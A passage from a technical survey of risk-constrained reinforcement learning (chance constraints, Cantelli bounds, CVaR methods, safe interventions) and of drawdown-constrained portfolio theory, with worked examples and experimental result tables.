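Tangri and Calliess replace the count of violations with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution whose mean is below d,

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives the surrogate constraint

μ + σ√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d.

At δ = 2%, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the ceiling. About two would be enough if costs had a normal distribution. The extra distance is needed because the guarantee holds for any distribution, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

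The all-fast plan has a mean loss of 10 and a standard deviation of about 31.5. With a ceiling of 100, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 10.9% on the probability of exceeding the ceiling, so the plan fails at δ = 5% even though it loses more than 100 on only 0.4% of paths. It would pass only with a ceiling of at least about 147.

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) had already applied Cantelli's inequality to reinforcement learning, together with Boole's inequality. Boole's splits a joint constraint into individual ones, and Cantelli's determines how far to keep the process from each boundary. Tangri and Calliess build Cantelli's inequality into Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the trust-region method for constraining expected cost, and call the result Canary.

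CPO needs quantities that add up over steps. The square of the total cost can be written as such a sum by keeping track of the accumulated cost. If the agent has already lost y and now loses c, the square grows by c² + 2yc. With two losses of 100, the first adds 10,000 and the second adds 30,000, for a total of 40,000, or 200². Canary therefore adds the accumulated cost to the agent's observations and treats c² + 2yc as a second cost. When no policy within the trust region meets the limit, Canary uses a recovery step, as CPO does. This step first brings the mean below the ceiling and then reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint.

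Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods on three simulated tasks, with δ = 2% and 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot must reach a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and incurs a cost for each visit to an icy tile. The table includes Canary, CPO with a cost of 1 for each path that exceeds the ceiling, and CVaR-CPO, which limits the average of the worst outcomes. Probabilities and rewards are averages over the second half of training. A run counts as safe if its average violation probability was at most 2%.

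| Task | Method | Violation probability | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
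| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, but on PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many safe runs and earned more reward. On EcoAnt, Canary's violation probability was only a tenth of the permitted limit. Unconstrained training earned a reward of 1,321 on that task, with violations on 69% of paths.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with the Cantelli constraint slightly violated. The typical EcoAnt policy had a mean cost 6.1 standard deviations below the ceiling, but the constraint requires seven. Most runs still met the 2% limit because the inequality is so loose, not because of the formal guarantee. Assuming a normal distribution would have given a much worse estimate of the violation probability at that distance, around one in a billion, which is roughly two million times too low.

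Canary's other advantage is that its estimate is steadier than a simple count of violations, because every path with a non-zero cost contributes to the mean and variance. This helps on EcoAnt, where nearly every movement uses energy. It helps much less if most paths have zero cost, and a sample that misses a rare, huge loss will understate the variance as well.

### Intervening during learning

Canary's policies can exceed the limit while still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposes SAILR, which overrides dangerous actions during training and is meant to produce a final policy that is safe without these overrides.

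SAILR limits the probability of entering an unsafe state, such as a fall, from which the agent cannot return. Since the agent can enter such a state only once on a path, assigning a cost of 1 to entry makes the expected cost equal to the probability of failure. The chance constraint then becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint, with no need for the union bound. The equality is exact for a discounted probability, which gives later failures less weight. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 has about 37% of the weight of one at the start.

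The method needs a backup policy, such as braking, that is likely to be safe from the starting state. Each step of training then works as follows:

1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. SAILR estimates the probability of failure if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy afterwards, and compares it with the probability under the backup policy alone.
3. If the difference is above a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. Otherwise the agent carries out the proposed action.
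4. The learning algorithm treats an intervention as the end of the path and applies a penalty, so the agent learns to avoid situations that trigger one.

Comparing the two probabilities matters in states where even the backup policy is likely to fail. In those states, a fixed limit on the probability of failure would block every action, even though braking is no safer than the alternatives.

Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy is nearly as safe as the backup policy, with an allowance for errors in learning and estimation. The allowance includes the term η/(1 − γ). In one version of the experiments, η was 0.08 and γ was 0.99, so this term was 8 and the bound was meaningless, because a probability can't exceed 1. Other versions avoided this problem by using η = 0. The agent may also lose reward if the best policy passes through situations where SAILR would intervene.

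In the experiments, a point robot earned reward for following a circle that extended beyond its permitted area, and a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a height range. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO and two primal-dual methods. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer, and its final performance was similar to CPO's.

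An intervention rule with one-step lookahead had no violations during half-cheetah training, but the policy it produced was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the intervention. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule left some states in which every action triggered an intervention. An agent may gain by entering such a state if it earns enough reward on the way. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on entry and a penalty of 1 on the next step give a total of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is more than a safe alternative worth zero. Without the intervention, the same choice leads to failure. Rules that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without intervention.

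### The size of the permitted violations

The main objection to chance constraints is that they do not account for the size of the violations they permit. With a ceiling of 100 and δ = 2%, a 1% chance of losing 101 and a 1% chance of losing a million both satisfy the constraint. CVaR does account for the size of violations.

A chance constraint can also remove the incentive to limit the damage after a violation. In the ten-step example, an agent with a ceiling of 100 that has already lost 200 can go fast for the rest of the path without raising its probability of violation. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) found this behaviour in a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a restricted area. Once the vehicle had entered the area, the optimal policy kept driving through it, because the path already counted as unsafe and only the running cost still mattered. The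 union-bound method is more conservative overall, but it penalizes every unsafe step, so the agent still has a reason to leave.

The objection applies less to the two bounds above. The Kelly condition limits the probability of losses of every size, and the limit is much lower for larger losses. The Cantelli surrogate accounts for size through the mean and variance of the loss. With a ceiling of 100, it rejects a 1% chance of losing a million because the mean loss is 10,000.

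Chance constraints are easy to explain and check because they limit a probability. Readers can understand "at most one run in a hundred loses more than 100" without knowing about risk measures, and an auditor can test it by counting. If none of 299 fresh, independent runs loses more than 100, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true probability of such a loss is below 1%. The auditor would learn little about the mean loss from the same runs, because a loss too rare to appear among them could be of any size.

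A policy chosen for its good results in training may partly have been lucky, so it must be tested on fresh runs. Lu and Yi include such a test in a second algorithm, which accepts a policy only if the observed violation rate plus a safety margin is within the limit. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 18,400 runs. Stricter limits require more runs. Confirming a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs even with no violations, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely with a physical robot.

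## Limits on the average of the worst outcomes

Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR limit distinguishes a 1% chance of losing 101 from a 1% chance of losing a million. The average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 20.2 for the first gamble and 200,000 for the second, so a CVaR limit of 100 rules out only the second.

### The minimisation formula

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise directly. The designer has to find the point where the worst 5% of outcomes begin, and that point moves whenever the policy changes. In 2000, Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that CVaR is also the result of a minimisation over a single number. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, give the version for costs. With α as the worst fraction, it reads

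CVaR_α(C) = min over y of { y + E[(C − y)⁺] / α },

where (C − y)⁺ is the amount by which the loss C exceeds a trial threshold y, or zero if C is below y. The minimum occurs when y is the value at risk, so the search also finds the point where the worst outcomes begin.

For the all-fast plan in the ten-step example, with α = 5%, the formula gives:

| Trial threshold y | Mean excess over y | y + excess / 0.05 |
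|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 50 | 5.22 | 154 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 109 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 200 |

The lowest value in the last column is the CVaR, which is 109. Every other value in the column is an upper bound on it. A designer can therefore show that a plan meets a CVaR limit by finding just one y at which the expression is within the limit.

Suppose the CVaR of the worst 5% of paths is limited to 50. A plan with five or fewer fast steps has less than a 5% chance of any loss, so the worst 5% of paths include every path with a loss and some without one. The best y is then 0, and CVaR is the mean loss divided by 0.05, or 20 for each fast step. Two fast steps give a CVaR of 40 and three give 60, so a fixed plan may go fast at most twice. The earlier limit of 5 on the mean loss allowed five fast steps, which have a CVaR of 100.

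Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that the CVaR of a non-negative loss never exceeds its mean divided by α. A designer could therefore keep the CVaR within the limit of 50 by limiting the mean to 2.5. This is no stricter than necessary in the example, but it can be far too strict when losses are frequent and small. If the loss is always 10, its CVaR is also 10, but the bound only shows that the CVaR is at most 200.

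### Why CVaR does not break into steps

Unlike the mean loss, the CVaR of a path is not the sum of the values for its steps. A single fast step has a CVaR of 20, so ten of them sum to 200, but the all-fast plan has a CVaR of only 109. The sum is too high because most paths with a loss on one step have none on the others. It would be correct if the worst outcomes of all ten steps fell on the same paths.

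Some algorithms instead optimise a "dynamic" CVaR, which is calculated backwards by taking the CVaR of each step's cost plus the risk of what follows. In the example, this also gives 200. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) note that dynamic CVaR lets an agent optimise state by state, but is hard to interpret and can make the agent too cautious or too optimistic. They use the CVaR of the whole path, which they call static.

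Static CVaR is also time-inconsistent. The plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. *The Temporal Dimension of Risk* (Mahmoud, 2016) describes consistency as the requirement that judgements based on a risk measure do not contradict each other over time.

Suppose half of all paths are safe. On the other half, the agent must choose between a guaranteed loss of 30 and a 2% chance of losing 100. The agent minimizes CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes.

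| Option | CVaR judged from the start | CVaR judged at the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2% chance of losing 100 | 20 | 40 |

Judged from the start, the gamble is better because only 1% of all paths lose 100. An agent that recalculates when it reaches the choice will prefer the certain loss. Its preference reverses because the worst 5% of all paths can all lie in the dangerous half, where they make up 10% of the paths. If the agent judged the choice by the worst 10% of paths in that half, the gamble would again have a CVaR of 20 and the agent would keep to its plan.

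The best action can also depend on past losses. In the ten-step example with a CVaR limit of 100, a plan that ignores past losses can take at most five fast steps on average, which earns 20. An agent that goes fast until its first loss and then stays slow earns 29.1 on average. It never loses more than 100, so its CVaR is within the limit.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to find such plans with dynamic programming, the standard method of working backwards from the end of the path. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe the approach for rewards. For costs, it works as follows:

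1. Fix a value of y in the minimisation formula.
2. Add the running total of past losses to the state, so that the policy can depend on it.
3. Charge nothing during the path. At the end, charge the amount by which the total exceeds y.
4. Find the policy with the lowest expected charge. For a fixed y, this is an ordinary Markov decision process.
5. Repeat for other values of y and keep the best result.

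Fixing y removes the reversal in the coin-toss example. With y fixed at 0, the agent compares an expected charge of 2 for the gamble with a charge of 30 for the certain loss, both at the start and when it makes the choice.

The same search works when the agent maximises reward under a CVaR limit. In the ten-step example with a limit of 100, setting y = 0 requires a mean loss of at most 5, which permits a reward of 20. Setting y = 100 requires the expected charge to be zero, so the agent must never have a second loss. Going fast until the first loss meets this condition and earns 29.1, and no other y does better. The method's drawbacks are a larger state, a search over y, and a charge that arrives only at the end of the path, which makes it harder to learn which actions caused it.

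### Learning from the worst paths

A policy-gradient method samples paths from the current policy and changes the policy's parameters in the direction that should improve its objective. Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published a version for CVaR in 2015. It applies CVaR to the return, or total reward, so the worst paths are those with the lowest returns and the agent maximises their average. Each round has four steps:

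1. Run the current policy many times and record the return of each path.
2. Find the return that marks the boundary of the worst fraction α.
3. Discard every path above the boundary.
4. Make the actions on the remaining paths less likely, in proportion to how far each path's return is below the boundary.

With α = 5%, the third step discards 95% of the paths, including the most successful ones, so the agent can discover a good strategy and learn nothing from it. Mead and colleagues also describe how learning stops altogether when the worst paths all have the same return, because none is below the boundary and the update is zero.

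The ten-step example comes close to this. Among a thousand all-fast paths, the worst 50 include about 46 with exactly one loss. These one-loss paths lie on the boundary and have no weight, so the update depends entirely on about four paths with two or more losses.

Return Capping keeps all the paths but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap, and the agent maximises the average capped return. Mead and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the best possible CVaR if the cap is the value at risk of a policy with the best CVaR. The worst fraction α of paths can add at most α times the best CVaR to the average, and the remaining paths can add at most 1 − α times the cap. The policy used to set the cap reaches both maxima, so any policy that maximises the average must reach them too.

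Capping also gives the agent a reward at each step, equal to the change in the capped running total. If the cap is 10 and the total rises from 8 to 13, the reward for that step is 2. The right cap is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from the sampled paths, adjusts it gradually after each round and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum. The CVaR of any known policy, such as one that does nothing, is a safe choice for this minimum.

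Mead and colleagues tested Return Capping in a maze with α = 5%. A guard appeared on the short route 20% of the time and imposed a random penalty averaging 32. Return Capping learned to take the long route around the guard in all six runs, while the original CVaR policy gradient never reached the goal in six runs. A stronger version of the policy gradient, which used PPO but still discarded most paths, took the long route in two runs, took the short route in one and failed to reach the goal in three. In a road-navigation task, also with α = 5%, this version performed about as well as Return Capping in six of eight runs but failed to reach the destination in the other two.

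A higher minimum cap was closer to the theoretical ideal, but in the mazes it led the agent to settle on the short route before it discovered the long one. In a betting game, the higher minimum worked best.

Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. A quantile is the return that a given share of paths fall below. Dynamic programming can be adapted to quantiles by changing the quantile level along the path according to the rewards already collected. A neural network can therefore learn quantiles from every step of every path. The algorithm adds a quantile-based update to the usual CVaR update, which leaves the objective unchanged because the average tail quantile is CVaR. It is not yet known whether the quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting point.

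The researchers ran each task ten times, with only 20 paths per round. In a grid maze with α = 10%, the original method therefore learned from two paths per round, and it failed to find a reasonable policy. The quantile method quickly settled on the safe route. Return Capping earned high returns but did not find the safe route on every run, even though the researchers gave it the correct cap.

In a lunar-landing task with α = 20%, landing on the right added a random reward with an average of zero. Only the quantile method learned to land on the left almost every time. Mead and colleagues had criticised this kind of test because an agent that ignores risk can land on the left without lowering its average reward. They added a bonus of 70 for landing on the right, so an agent had to give up the bonus to avoid the risk. Return Capping still learned to land on the left, but it needed 400,000 extra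 training steps to find a suitable minimum cap.

### Quantile critics

These policy-gradient methods maximise the CVaR of reward without a separate limit on cost. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, enforces a CVaR limit on cost with the help of a critic, a network that predicts future costs. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version whose critic predicts quantiles:

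1. For each state and action, the critic predicts many quantiles of the total future cost.
2. After a step, the algorithm compares these predictions with the cost of that step plus the discounted predictions for the next state.
3. It corrects the predictions unequally. For the 95th percentile, an underestimate counts 19 times as much as an overestimate of the same size.
4. The average of the highest quantiles gives an estimate of CVaR.
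5. The policy maximises reward minus λ times this estimate, and λ rises while CVaR is above the limit.

The critic learns from every step, including stored ones, so it doesn't waste data by discarding paths. However, it uses the same fraction α in every state and counts only future costs. In the coin-toss example, it would rank the certain loss above the gamble at the point of choice, although the gamble gives a lower CVaR for the whole path.

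Caution can also prevent the agent from finding a safe solution. McCarthy and colleagues showed this in a maze where the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes (CVaR) was limited to 5. The short route had a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while the long route always had a cost of 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route had a mean cost of 4.7 and a CVaR of 20, so it met an expected-cost limit of 5 but not the CVaR limit. WCSAC found the long route in six of ten runs, but in only three when the chance of a guard was 10%. In the failed runs, it took neither route, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one.

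ORAC trains several critics and explores more optimistically where they disagree. It uses estimates of reward somewhat above the critics' average and of CVaR somewhat below it, and shifts its exploratory actions accordingly. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs at the 15% setting and in eight at the 10% setting, while an agent with an expected-cost limit never took it.

McCarthy and colleagues also ran experiments on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which a robot must reach a goal or press buttons, and on CityLearn, which simulates a building's energy use during occasional power cuts. In CityLearn, cost measures deviations from the desired temperature. Each row of the table gives averages over ten training runs.

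| Task and tail | CVaR limit | WCSAC reward | WCSAC CVaR | ORAC reward | ORAC CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, worst 50% | 10 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 34.2 | 8.9 |
| Goal, worst 25% | 10 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 32.8 | 10.0 |
| Buttons, worst 50% | 10 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| Buttons, worst 25% | 10 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | 720 | −1,418 | 700 | −1,299 | 703 |

ORAC met the limit in four of the five settings and WCSAC in two, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The difference from the expected-cost agent was much larger. On the goal task, that agent's reward was slightly higher, at 35.1, but its worst 25% of episodes had an average cost of 31. In CityLearn, its reward was −606, and even its average cost exceeded 720. ORAC is meant to produce a safe final policy and does not guarantee safety while it explores.

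Keswani and colleagues address another weakness of WCSAC, which is that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, λ stays too low and violations continue. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, still uses a quantile critic to train the policy, but it adjusts λ according to the CVaR of recently completed episodes. They tested it on ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and a tail of the worst 50%. Its mean cost was below the limit on all ten tasks and the lowest of six methods on seven, including one tie. On a walking robot, SL-SAC had a mean cost of 5.1 and a reward of 3,004, compared with 29.1 and 2,705 for WCSAC. When a point robot had to follow a circle, SL-SAC did worse than a standard expected-cost method, which had a reward of 70 and a cost of 4, compared with 47 and 19 for SL-SAC. The results give mean costs rather than CVaR, so they do not directly show how well SL-SAC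 controls the tail.

The worst 50% is also a mild choice of tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the critic's error in CVaR is at most its root-mean-square error across all quantiles, divided by √α. This bound is about 1.4 times the root-mean-square error for the worst 50% and about 4.5 times for the worst 5%. A strict guarantee would require the designer to lower the limit by the size of the bound. Keswani and colleagues did not lower it in their experiments, because the true error is unknown and they judged it to be small. In a driving simulator with a very low limit of 0.1, every method they tested stayed above the limit.

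Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on five simulated tasks, training 175 policies. Their own method, BCPPO, limits mean cost and adds a penalty where several cost critics disagree, so it does not enforce a CVaR limit. Of the 175 policies, 18 kept mean cost within the limit but had a CVaR above it. The researchers used an artificial cost with occasional spikes, and measured CVaR over the worst 5% of 20 episodes, which is a single episode.

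The amount of reward lost by lowering CVaR varied widely between tasks. On a navigation task, a standard primal-dual method had a CVaR of 2.01, while a PPO method that gives more weight to the worst paths lowered it to 0.05, with reward falling only from 18.8 to 17.1. On a hopping robot, the PPO method lowered CVaR from 0.099 to 0.009, but reward fell from 3,498 to 607. The researchers' reproduction of WCSAC had an even lower CVaR on the navigation task, 0.006, but earned practically no reward. They did not retune the methods for each task, so these figures reflect the particular settings used.

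### Averages of the worst drawdowns

A designer can apply CVaR to drawdown within a path or across paths. Conditional drawdown at risk, which Alexei Chekhlov, Stanislav Uryasev and Michael Zabarankin developed in the early 2000s, averages the worst drawdowns along a path. Conditional expected drawdown, which Goldberg and Mahmoud introduced in *Drawdown* (2016), takes the maximum drawdown of each path and averages the worst of these maximums.

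The agent in the earlier example starts with wealth of 1,000, goes fast on all ten steps and has one loss. If the loss comes on the first step, drawdown is 9.7% after that step and 9.4% after the next, then shrinks slowly. If the loss comes on the last step, drawdown is zero for nine steps and then 9.4%. The maximum drawdowns are almost the same, but the average of the worst two steps, which is conditional drawdown at risk for the worst 20% of the path, is about 9.6% for the early loss and 4.7% for the late one. The averages differ because the agent spends longer below its peak after the early loss.

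Conditional expected drawdown does not depend on how long the fall lasts, but it reflects the chance of several losses. For the all-fast plan, the maximum drawdown averages about 10.4% over the worst 5% of paths. Most of these paths have one early loss, and a few have two or more.

Goldberg and Mahmoud measure drawdown as the absolute fall in cumulative return rather than as a fraction of the peak. With this definition, the conditional expected drawdown of a mixed portfolio is at most the weighted average of the conditional expected drawdowns of its parts. The measure is therefore convex and suits standard optimisation methods.

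They applied it to daily returns on US shares and government bonds from 1982 to 2013:

| Measure, worst 10% | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss | 2.19% | 0.49% |
| Average maximum drawdown over six months | 47% | 29% |
| Average maximum drawdown over five years | 57% | 35% |

Shares look more than four times as risky as bonds when risk is measured by daily losses, but only 1.6 times as risky when it is measured by six-month drawdowns. Goldberg and Mahmoud suggest that bonds occasionally have long runs of small daily losses that add up to a large drawdown. Their measure of drawdown was correlated with the tendency of one day's return to resemble the previous day's, at 0.75 for shares and 0.69 for bonds. The average of the worst daily losses was less correlated with this tendency, at 0.52 for shares and 0.39 for bonds.

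Both drawdown measures depend on how often the investor records wealth. Daily data can miss a crash that reverses within hours. A limit on either measure, like a limit on any average over a tail, can permit a very large drawdown if it is rare enough.

### Drawdown as a measure of training reliability

Researchers have also used drawdown to measure how reliably an agent learns. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) define drawdown at each evaluation in a training run as the fall in performance from the best result so far. They average the worst drawdowns within the run, much as conditional drawdown at risk does, and call the result long-term risk across time.

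A companion measure, short-term risk, averages the worst drops between consecutive evaluations. If performance falls by 2 points at each of 20 evaluations, the largest single drop is 2, but the final drawdown is 40. Slow forgetting that may not show up in short-term risk is therefore visible in long-term risk. But drawdown is more sensitive to the evaluation schedule, so Chan and colleagues recommend using it to compare algorithms only when they are evaluated equally often. They also divide each algorithm's results by its range of performance.

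Chan and colleagues applied all their reliability measures to five algorithms for continuous control and four for Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. An algorithm can reach a high score and then lose much of it, which matters if the agent is already deployed in the real world or if the designer stops training at an arbitrary point.

Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, soon adopted these measures. They studied TD3, an algorithm that could learn to balance a pendulum perfectly and then do much worse at the next evaluation. They replaced the policy that guides learning only when a statistical test on ten episodes per policy indicated that the new one was better. They described their measure of risk as the CVaR of drawdown, but the risk results they discuss use drops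 between consecutive evaluations. On that measure, their method was more stable than ordinary TD3 overall. A simpler rule, which kept the policy with the highest measured average without testing it again, scored about as well as their method.

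## Drawdown limits in investment theory

In *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, Grossman and Zhou (1993) required wealth to stay above a fixed fraction of its highest value so far, at every moment and on every path rather than on average. Under a 20% drawdown limit, an investor whose wealth has peaked at 100 may never have less than 80. If wealth later reaches 150, this floor rises to 120 and never falls back. Hernández-Bustos and Hernández-Hernández (2022) note in *Portfolio management under drawdown constraint in discrete-time financial markets* that the floor ranges from 75% to 90% of the peak in investment management.

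### The cushion rule

Grossman and Zhou's investor trades continuously between a risky asset and a safe one, seeking the highest long-run growth rate of expected utility. Utility describes how much the investor values each level of wealth, and Grossman and Zhou used utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. Without a drawdown limit, an investor with such a function keeps a constant share of wealth in the risky asset. Hernández-Bustos and Hernández-Hernández point out that this strategy breaks the drawdown limit with probability one.

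The best strategy under the limit depends on the cushion, the amount by which wealth exceeds the floor. If W is current wealth, M its peak so far and D the drawdown limit, then

cushion = W − (1 − D)M, and risky position = m × cushion.

The multiple m is a constant that depends on the risky asset's expected return and volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) and on the investor's risk aversion. Suppose the risky asset returns 6% a year more than the safe one on average, with a volatility of 20%. For an investor with logarithmic utility, who follows the Kelly rule when there is no limit, m is 0.06/0.2² = 1.5. At a peak of 100 with a 20% limit, the cushion is 20 and the investor puts 30 in the risky asset. If wealth falls to 90, the position shrinks to 15, and at 81 it is 1.5. With wealth of 100 and no limit, the same investor would borrow 50 and hold 150 in the risky asset.

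An investor who follows this rule never breaks the limit if prices move continuously. Each 1% fall in the price costs the investor 1.5% of the remaining cushion, and the investor then reduces the position in proportion, so the cushion can become very small but never runs out. This works for any multiple m, as long as the investor can trade before the price has moved far. A sudden fall of more than 1/m would use up the whole cushion.

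Constant-proportion portfolio insurance uses the same formula, but its floor does not depend on the peak. Grossman and Zhou found that the moving floor affects how the investor's position changes when wealth is at its peak. Suppose wealth of 100 is equally likely to rise to 101 or fall to 99. A rise lifts the floor from 80 to 80.8, but a fall leaves it at 80. Average wealth stays at 100 but the average floor rises to 80.4, so the investor can expect to reduce the risky position. Close to the floor, the peak is too far away to matter, and the investor can expect to increase the position. Grossman and Zhou conjectured that if many investors behaved this way, their reluctance to take more risk at all-time highs could create "resistance" levels in the market.

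### From unlimited to limited strategies

Jakša Cvitanić and Ioannis Karatzas showed in 1994 that the drawdown limit need not make the problem much harder, even though the floor depends on the whole history of wealth. As Agarwal and Sircar (2016) recount in *Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio*, they extended the problem to several risky assets and used an auxiliary process to link it to a problem without a drawdown limit, whose solution was already known.

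Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, generalised this link with a formula that converts any unlimited strategy into one that respects the limit. Let V be wealth under the unlimited strategy and V* its peak so far, with a starting value of 1. The converted strategy has wealth

X = (V*)^D × (1 − D + D × V/V*).

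The first factor is the peak of the converted wealth. The second is the ratio of converted wealth to that peak, which can't fall below 1 − D because V is never negative. The formula multiplies every drawdown by D. The table shows one path under a 20% limit.

| Unlimited wealth | Drawdown | Converted wealth | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (new peak) | 0% | 1.15 | 0% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 1.03 | 10% |
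| 0.20 | 90% | 0.94 | 18% |
| 4.00 (new peak) | 0% | 1.32 | 0% |

The formula also dampens gains. Unlimited wealth has to grow 32-fold for converted wealth to double, because 32 to the power 0.2 is 2.

An investor can produce the converted wealth by keeping the cushion in the unlimited strategy and the rest in the safe asset. The formula holds for every price path, regardless of how probable each path is. It also works in reverse, so every strategy that respects the limit corresponds to exactly one unlimited strategy. Cherny and Obłój therefore dropped the limit, changed the utility function to compensate, and converted the solution of this new problem into a strategy that respects the limit.

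For an investor with relative risk aversion ρ, the new risk aversion is (1 − D) + ρD. Logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1, which the formula leaves unchanged. A more cautious investor with a risk aversion of 3 and a 20% limit uses 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. This investor holds 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07, times the cushion in the risky asset above, compared with 1.5 times for the logarithmic investor. Without a limit, their holdings would differ much more, with the cautious investor holding 50% of wealth in the asset and the logarithmic investor 150%. A tight drawdown limit therefore accounts for most of the strategy's caution, whatever the investor's own attitude to risk.

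Cherny and Obłój also allow more general floors, such as one that rises only when wealth passes certain thresholds. They measure wealth relative to a baseline asset, typically a savings account, so between peaks the floor in dollars grows at the rate of interest. They describe a drawdown limit on wealth measured in dollars as a challenging topic for further work.

### The cost in long-run growth

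In *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments*, Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2012) calculated how much the limit reduces growth in a general market with continuous prices. With probability one, no strategy that respects a drawdown limit D has a long-run growth rate above D times the rate under the Kelly rule. The converted Kelly strategy achieves this maximum.

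In the example, the Kelly rule beats the safe asset by 4.5% a year in the long run. A 50% drawdown limit reduces this to 2.25%, and a 20% limit to 0.9%. Under the 20% limit, the investor keeps 20% of wealth in the Kelly portfolio at the peak, 11% at a drawdown of 10%, and 2.4% at a drawdown of 18%. An investor who always kept 20% in the Kelly portfolio would gain 1.62% a year over the safe asset, nearly twice as much as under the 20% limit, but would eventually suffer drawdowns of every size short of a total loss.

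Cherny and Obłój (2013) proved in *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints* that a fixed floor does not reduce the best long-run growth rate of expected utility, provided that some strategy can stay above the floor using only part of the starting wealth. For example, an investor with 100 and a fixed floor of 80 can leave 80 in the savings account and put 20 in the Kelly portfolio. The portfolio eventually becomes much larger than the savings, so total wealth grows at the full Kelly rate in the long run. Total wealth is only about a fifth of what it would have been without the floor, but this constant factor does not affect the long-run rate. With a 20% drawdown limit, the investor has to set aside four fifths of wealth again at every new peak, which permanently lowers the growth rate.

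Kardaras and colleagues also show that the converted Kelly strategy infinitely often comes arbitrarily close to its floor and reaches new peaks. The investor must therefore accept periods with almost nothing in the risky asset.

Over a limited period, another strategy may be better than the converted Kelly strategy. In one example, the period ends when the drawdown of the full Kelly strategy first reaches the limit, and the best choice is to follow the full Kelly strategy until then. However, an investor who has to continue afterwards has no cushion left and must stay in the safe asset forever. When the period is long, the best strategy starts out very close to the converted Kelly strategy.

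The cushion rule also depends on the investor's goal. Agarwal and Sircar consider an investor who wants final wealth to be as close as possible to its peak at the end of a fixed period. With constant volatility, this investor sells the risky asset as wealth approaches its peak. Under the cushion rule, the holding would be largest there, relative to the peak. Even this case has no closed-form solution, so they computed approximations. With randomly changing volatility, an investor following the approximate strategy keeps the risky asset for longer near the peak.

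### Trading at fixed intervals

Most investors, and all agents that act step by step, can adjust their positions only at intervals. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the strategy can fail to maximize long-run growth under this restriction.

The link between limited and unlimited strategies is no longer exact in this setting, because Cherny and Obłój's formula requires the peak to rise continuously, and at fixed intervals every new peak comes as a jump. Suppose an investor at a peak of 100 with a 20% limit puts 20 in a fund that gains 50% in one step. The investor's wealth rises to 110, but the formula gives 108.4. The continuous-time proof of optimality therefore doesn't apply here.

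Whether the limit still holds depends on the worst one-step return that the model allows. Hernández-Bustos and Hernández-Hernández call an action admissible only if it keeps wealth above the floor for every possible price change. Their model allows all risky assets to become worthless in a single step. Ignoring interest and inflation, an investor at the peak with a 20% limit and no short positions can therefore hold at most 20% of wealth in risky assets. They use dynamic programming to find the best long-run growth rate, tracking the ratio of wealth to its peak, and prove that an optimal strategy exists under suitable conditions.

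### Which positions are safe

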